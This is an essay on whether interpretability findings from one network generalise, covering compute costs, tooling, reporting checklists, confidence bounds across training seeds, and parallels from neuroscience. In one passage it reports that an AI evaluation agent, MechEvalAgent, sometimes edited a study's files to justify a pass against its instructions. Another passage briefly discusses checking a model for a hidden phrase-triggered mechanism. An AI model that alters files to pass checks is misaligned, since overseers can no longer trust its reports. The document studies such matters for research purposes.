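A transcoder can train on much less text than a language model. If it trained on a billion tokens, to pick a figure for illustration, a transcoder of this size would need about 13 hours on one A100, or $20, by the same rule of thumb. A transcoder for Pythia-12B with the same ratio of features to model width would have about 121 billion weights. Training it on the same text would take roughly 1,700 hours and cost $2,700. Some designs need more weights, and a team may have to train several versions to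 find good settings.

On these assumptions, a transcoder adds only about 2% to the computing needed to train a new copy of a small model. Making sure the transcoder is good enough is probably harder. In Jacopin's rhyme-planning study, the size of the effect depended heavily on the choice of transcoder. If researchers train one transcoder for each of ten seeds, some of the differences they find between seeds may come from the transcoders. To measure this, they would need to train more than one transcoder for at least some of the seeds.

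Public transcoders, like the ones Jacopin used, remove the cost of training transcoders for some popular models and make it easier to compare families. They don't help with a seed test, because the developers released only one training run of each model.

McCann's rotations might let researchers reuse one network's sparse autoencoder on copies trained from other seeds. Finding the rotation only requires running both networks on the same text, which takes much less compute than training a new autoencoder. However, the features matched only moderately after rotation, so a reused autoencoder could miss some that are specific to the second copy.

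### Researchers' time

For tests on released models, people's time probably costs more than computing. Assuming a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, the 97.5 GPU-hours that Dotsinski and colleagues used cost less than one day of a researcher's work. Before the five-person team could run the experiments, they had to work with code spread over several branches, make substantial changes to many scripts, add missing experiments, fix errors and rewrite the plotting code in another programming language.

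Training new seeds of larger models costs more relative to a researcher's time. By the rule of thumb, training nine copies of Pythia-160M costs about $9,300, or less than five weeks of one researcher's time at the same rate. Training nine copies of Pythia-12B costs as much as about seven years of full-time work.

Shared software can reduce the time spent on each additional model. Some of that time goes to handling differences in how developers name and arrange the parts of their models. TransformerLens, the library that Dotsinski and colleagues used, needs separate code for each architecture. NNsight gives access to the internal signals of many models, including models on remote machines, so a researcher doesn't always need a GPU large enough to hold the model. nnterp, a library built on NNsight, gives corresponding parts the same names across the model families it supports.

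*MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) combines these tools into one framework. A researcher writes an experiment as a series of steps, such as recording signals, choosing heads, patching them and measuring the result. Each step passes its results to the next in a standard format. In principle, the researcher could run the same series on another supported model by changing the model's name, but would still have to find the relevant heads again and adapt the prompts to the new tokenizer.

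So far, the evidence that Murano works comes from repeating known results. Makou and colleagues used it to test the published IOI heads in GPT-2 small. Patching the three name movers lowered the logit difference the most, and patching the two negative heads raised it the most. They also repeated an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B that shifts the model's activations along a direction separating true statements from false ones. They obtained effects of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original paper, where an effect of 1 means closing the whole gap between the model's responses to true and false statements.

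Both are reproductions on the same network, so they don't show how much work Murano saves when a researcher moves to another one. Makou and colleagues report that the main code for one part of the LLaMA experiment takes 10 statements in Murano and 14 in NNsight, but they did not measure running time, users' time or error rates.

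## What should papers report, and is one network ever enough?

One network is enough if a paper makes claims only about that network. To support a claim about other networks, a paper has to test some of them, and a wider claim needs more varied tests. Of six standards proposed in 2025 and 2026 for what interpretability papers should report, most concern repeated analysis of a single network, and none requires a second training seed.

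### Repeating the analysis

Méloux and colleagues, who measured how much circuits vary within one network, want every circuit paper to report that variation. Researchers would resample their prompts at least 100 times, search for the circuit each time, and publish the average overlap between the circuits and the spread in their error. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. Its own circuits averaged only 0.56 under this kind of resampling. Researchers could still publish circuits below 0.8, with a warning that the structure is unreliable.

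Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to justify their settings, try others, and report when a mechanism appears only under one particular set. These settings include how strongly researchers disrupt the input. In one test on GPT-2 small, the team corrupted prompts with random noise at levels from 0.01 to 5, and the circuit changed with the level. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2, which a study with a single noise level could not have shown.

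Automated explanations of features have a similar problem. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes the feature. Another model uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's score. Researchers use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked how much the scores depend on the scoring procedure. For one common score on Pythia-160M, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation, and the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%.

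They measure reliability as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features),

where the variance within features comes from scoring the same feature again under other conditions. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. When only the random examples changed, the reliability of that score was about zero in both of the models they studied.

Their checklist, from July 2026, has five fields:

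- the text corpus, with its size and type;
- the number of example texts and how the researchers chose them;
- the number of independent draws of examples;
- the model that wrote the explanations;
- at least one measure of stability.

A paper with a single draw has to list that as a limitation. There is no field for training seeds, although van der Ben and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features.

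A stable result can still be spurious. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list similar false findings in AI and propose a simple check for them by running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. They gave 300 texts from film reviews to an untrained copy of BERT. Several of the main directions in its signals correlated with whether a text was positive, and a simple classifier predicted this from the signals better than it should have.

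If a method finds an equally convincing mechanism in an untrained network, its result for the trained one means little. This test takes little compute because it doesn't require training another network. But it only checks the method, so it can't show whether another trained network has the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues themselves call it a very low bar.

### Trying the finding on other models

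MechEvalAgent, an AI system built on Claude Code, reruns the code behind an interpretability study and fills in a checklist. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tried it on 30 studies. One checklist item requires error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for the main results, with a clear explanation of the variability they capture. The explanation matters because an error bar calculated over prompts does not show how much results vary between training seeds.

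That item failed in 24 of the 30 studies, including all 20 by AI agents but only four of the ten by human researchers. Bai and colleagues didn't choose those ten at random, so the 40% failure rate isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Another item does require a second network. MechEvalAgent has to show that the finding holds on a new model in at least one example, and it gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model. This is a spot check, and for some findings the system only checked whether the early layers of the new model did roughly the same thing, which the human judges considered insufficient. Bai and colleagues warn that a pass doesn't guarantee that the result transfers.

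MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checklist items. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, plus 51 that they missed. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per study, while the system typically took less than half an hour for a study by AI agents and about an hour for one by human researchers. But it isn't fully trustworthy. In early runs, it sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, which its instructions forbade.

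*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead offers a fixed set of models for comparing methods that find circuits: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The team also trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), so researchers can count how many of the correct edges a method finds. The benchmark scores each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

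MIB makes it normal to test a method on four model families, but it ranks methods and doesn't check whether a particular mechanism recurs across models. GPT-2 small answers at most 9% of the questions correctly on every task except IOI, so researchers can compare circuits in all four released models only on IOI. Each family appears in only one size and with one training seed, so a difference between two models could be due to family, size or seed.

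In a July 2026 position paper, Lan and colleagues think the field should develop its rules gradually. They propose a website where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper, and where others can respond at any time. Practices that prove useful would become community guidelines, open to revision like a Wikipedia page. The plan also includes a record of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

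The sample guidelines in the main text of Lan and colleagues' paper include testing several kinds of prompts, reporting negative cases and running the method on null baselines such as random models. None requires a second trained network, though the website could collect tests on a second network. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements, and they warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

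| Proposal | Repeated analysis of one network | Another trained network | Several training seeds | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability reporting (Méloux and colleagues) | Yes, at least 100 resamples | No | No | Too recent to judge |
| Checklist for feature explanations (van der Ben and colleagues) | Yes, or admit to a single draw | No | No | Too recent to judge |
| Random-weight test (Méloux and colleagues) | Yes, with an untrained network for comparison | No | No | Some earlier studies ran similar tests |
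| MechEvalAgent (Bai and colleagues) | Yes, as a rerun | Yes, one example | No | Its developers ran it on 30 studies |
| MIB (Mueller and colleagues) | No | Yes, for methods | No | Public leaderboards accept entries |
| Continuous reviewing (Lan and colleagues) | Encouraged | Not in the sample guidelines | No | Still a proposal in July 2026 |

Some researchers already repeat their analyses, though no rule requires it. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, drew three separate samples of prompts for every condition. Far fewer researchers compare several training runs, as He and colleagues did with ten Pythia runs.

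### How much does each extra seed buy?

Suppose that a share *p* of all the networks a training recipe could produce have a certain mechanism. Researchers train *n* copies with independent random seeds, and the chance that every copy has the mechanism is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. If all the copies do turn out to have it, the researchers can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. The smallest value they can't rule out is

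lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*).

Suppose researchers test three copies and find the mechanism in all of them. If only a third of all copies had it, this would happen about 3.7% of the time, which is below the 5% cutoff, so the researchers can reject that possibility. They can't reject 40%, because the chance would then be 6.4%. The lower bound for three copies is about 37%, where the chance is 5%.

| Copies tested, all with the mechanism | One-sided 95% lower bound on its share |
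|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 59 | 95% |

The first few copies help most. Finding a mechanism in all five copies tested is enough to show that most copies have it, and finding it in all nine extra runs that PolyPythias provides at each size raises the lower bound to 72%. Even finding it in all 25 MultiBERTs runs wouldn't show that at least 95% of copies have it. The bound is a minimum rather than a best guess, so nine successes out of nine are also compatible with every copy having the mechanism.

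When some copies lack the mechanism, the lower bound is the share of all such copies that would need to have it for a result at least this good to have a 5% chance. The bound is 61% when nine of ten copies have the mechanism, but only 14% when two of three do. In the study by He and colleagues, three heads or fewer were enough to switch the answer in nine of ten Pythia runs. If they had chosen three heads as the limit before looking at the results, they could have said with 95% confidence that this holds for at least 61% of such runs.

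These figures are valid only if researchers decide what counts as the mechanism before they look at the copies. If they relax the definition of a name mover until the ninth copy passes, the calculation is invalid. The network in which they discovered the mechanism doesn't count, because they chose the mechanism after finding it there. One original network and nine retrained copies therefore give *n* = 9.

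The copies also have to be independent, and researchers have to report all of them. Copies that share a data order support a claim about that data order only, which is why faults like the one in the special PolyPythias releases matter. A team may exclude runs in which training went wrong, but it should set the exclusion rule beforehand and limit its claim to runs that train normally.

The simple formula also assumes that the test never finds a mechanism that isn't there. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, use a version that allows for false positives. If the test wrongly reports the mechanism in a share α of the networks that lack it, the bound becomes

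(0.05^(1/*n*) − α) / (1 − α).

With a false-positive rate (α) of 5%, the bound for three copies falls from 37% to 34%, and with a rate of 20% it falls to 21%. For nine copies, it falls from 72% to 70% and 65%, respectively. Running the test on networks with random weights gives a rough estimate of α, although a trained network that solves the task differently would be a harder case. Missed mechanisms are less worrying because they make the bound too low rather than too high.

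None of this applies to other model families. If 59 out of 59 copies of Pythia-160M had name movers, that would be excellent evidence about Pythia-160M, but the formula would give no figure for Llama, because a Llama model isn't a random draw from Pythia's recipe. Five families can't be treated as five copies either. Trott points out that most available models were built for particular research or commercial interests and don't represent all possible models. Developers also borrow one another's designs and train on overlapping text, so the families aren't independent. A paper is more informative if it names each family and gives its result.

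### What happened when other fields faced this

Researchers who record from the brains of monkeys have argued about the same problem for years, because they often measure hundreds of neurons in only two animals. A saying in the field is that "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth." Lazic criticised researchers who treat many measurements from the same few animals as if they were independent in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. The equivalent in interpretability would be to test a claim about language models on 1,000 prompts in one network and count them as 1,000 independent tests. Using more prompts makes the result for that network more precise but doesn't increase the number of networks tested.

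Christopher Fiorillo, one of the researchers Lazic criticised, replied that the field had made substantial progress with two monkeys per study because most of the phenomena it studies vary relatively little between brains. He added that researchers mostly want to compare responses across neurons, not animals.

Fries and Maris calculated how much a second monkey adds to a study. If both animals show an effect, researchers can conclude only that at least 18% of all such animals would show it. Fries and Maris consider 50% the lowest useful figure. Reaching it takes five animals, and reaching 90% takes 30. They argue that a second monkey adds too little to justify its use, so they recommend studying either one animal, with a claim about that animal only, or at least five.

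Another researcher, Laurens, then proposed a compromise: test three animals and accept whatever the majority show. Psarou, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2025), in *Would you agree if N is three?*, replied that this works only if nearly all animals are alike. The majority of three is misleading 2.8% of the time if 10% of animals are unusual, and 10.4% of the time if 20% are. Keeping the error below 5% requires at least 87% of animals to be typical, and a researcher who is willing to assume that has little need for the second and third animals.

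The debate has had a limited effect on practice. *Stimulus-specific plasticity of macaque V1 spike rates and gamma* (2021) used two to four animals for each dataset and explicitly limited its conclusions to those animals. But *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) still described using two monkeys as standard practice. Two papers can't show a trend, but the second shows that the old norm persists.

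Reinforcement learning is a closer parallel because the copies are neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues found that most papers still compared averages from a handful of runs without showing the uncertainty, which left the comparisons unreliable even with several seeds. They recommended reporting confidence intervals that take the number of runs into account.

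The arithmetic about monkeys also applies to networks, but the recommendation to stop at one mostly doesn't, because Fries and Maris wanted to avoid using animals for little benefit. A second copy of Pythia-160M is free to download and harms no one. The recommendation makes more sense for very large models, where another copy would be expensive.

### The case for one network

Trott distinguishes research that describes an individual case from research that aims at general conclusions. A paper of the first kind can report which heads perform IOI in GPT-2 small without also testing Llama. Trott thinks interpretability research mostly aims at general conclusions, since finding universal circuits is one of its stated goals. Still, the distinction means that a single-network study is fine in itself. Problems start when its authors or readers apply the result to networks that nobody has examined.

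**One case is enough to prove that something is possible.** Fries and Maris illustrate this by asking how many talking dogs an editor should require before publishing a report of one. Wang and colleagues needed only one network to show that a language model can perform a grammatical task through a chain of attention heads with distinct, understandable functions. Finding the same chain in nine more networks wouldn't strengthen the proof that this is possible.

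This is a good argument that such circuits can exist. But as Psarou and colleagues explain, one positive case can refute the idea that no animal has an effect, not the idea that most animals lack it. A talking dog is also more remarkable than most circuits. Every network that gets IOI right must do it somehow, so finding one method in one network is less surprising and is weaker evidence about the rest. Because an existence proof relies on a single network, with no second one to expose a mistake, repeated analysis and the random-weight test are more important.

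**A safety check concerns the model that people will use.** If a company wants to know whether its new model contains a hidden mechanism that makes it behave badly when a certain phrase appears, it needs to examine the weights it is about to release. Testing nine retrained copies would not answer that question, and could give false reassurance if none of them had the mechanism.

I see no good reply to this for the claim about that model. But heads can change function as training continues, as head 4.6 did in Pythia-160M, so the company has to repeat the check after each update. It also needs a reason to trust its method, which has to come from other networks. Models with a known circuit, like the fifth one in MIB, are useful for this because researchers can check whether the method finds that circuit.

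**Studying one network in depth can be more useful than testing many.** Spending a month on a second network leaves less time to understand the first. A shallow explanation can also pass the same weak test in a hundred networks and still be wrong, which is roughly what happened in the dispute over group multiplication.

But researchers had to test the latest explanation in that dispute on 100 copies to learn that it fitted about half of them. This suggests that researchers should do both, first understanding one network well enough to make a precise prediction and then testing that prediction on others. The later tests can appear in a separate paper, as long as the first paper doesn't present the prediction as already confirmed.

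Academics can't afford to retrain the largest models, and companies have little reason to train a frontier model twice just to compare circuits. A rule that every paper must include several seeds would improve the statistics, but it would push researchers towards small, old models and away from the ones that matter most for safety.

Trott acknowledges that most models come without extra seeds or checkpoints but argues that difficulty doesn't make a question less important. Researchers can still use the open model families Pythia or OLMo 2, and a paper doesn't have to test every kind of similarity. A study of where heads are located, for instance, doesn't need training checkpoints. For a large model, researchers can test other sizes and families and state that the effect of the seed is unknown.

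If networks hardly vary, one is representative. Fiorillo makes this argument about brains, and it could be true of some mechanisms. The timing of previous-token attention was nearly the same in all the Pythia seeds that Trott examined. But the number of heads needed to switch an IOI answer ranged from one to five in the runs that He and colleagues compared. Researchers can't know in advance which kind of mechanism they have, so they should measure variation rather than assume it is low.

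These arguments justify many single-network studies, but not general claims based on them. The claim "GPT-2 small uses name mover heads" requires testing only one network. "Networks trained like Pythia-160M usually have name mover heads" requires testing several seeds, and "language models use name mover heads" requires testing several families and sizes as well. A paper should state in its title or abstract which kind of claim it makes, so that readers don't have to infer it from the methods section. If it makes the second kind about a small model, it should usually test the claim when copies trained from other seeds are public.

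### A sample report

The table below shows how a paper could report all this for a hypothetical study of IOI. The researchers found the circuit in the released Pythia-160M and then tested it on nine retrained copies. One copy failed, which lowers the bound to 57%, from the 72% it would have been if all nine had passed. That is still enough to support the word "most" in the claim. They list Pythia-70M separately because it can't do the task, so its result doesn't count for or against the circuit.

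The overlap between circuits is below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest, so the claim covers the jobs that heads do, not the individual edges. The number of name movers varies more across copies than across repeated analyses of one network, which suggests that some of the difference between copies is real.

| Item | What the invented paper reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | Most networks trained like Pythia-160M have name mover heads that copy the remaining name and S-inhibition heads that steer them away from the repeated one |
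| Intended scope | Fully trained networks from the Pythia-160M recipe, on English sentences from 15 templates; no general claim about other sizes or families |
| Network of discovery | The released Pythia-160M, not counted in the test |
| Criterion, fixed in advance | At least one head does each job, and disabling either group of heads at least halves the logit difference |
| Training seeds | Nine copies with new starting weights and data order; eight met the criterion (one-sided 95% lower bound: 57%, assuming no false positives) |
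| Other sizes | Pythia-410M, one network: met. Pythia-70M: can't do the task, so not a test |
| Other families | GPT-2 small: met. Llama 3.2 1B: not met |
| Spread within one network | 100 resamples of the prompts in the original network: average edge overlap 0.64; both jobs found in 98 resamples; two to four name movers |
| Spread across copies | One to six name movers |
| Random-weight test | None of 20 untrained networks met the criterion |
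| Failures | Seed 7 was 92% accurate, but disabling its S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by only 12%. Llama 3.2 1B had name movers but no clear S-inhibition heads |
| Excluded runs | None |
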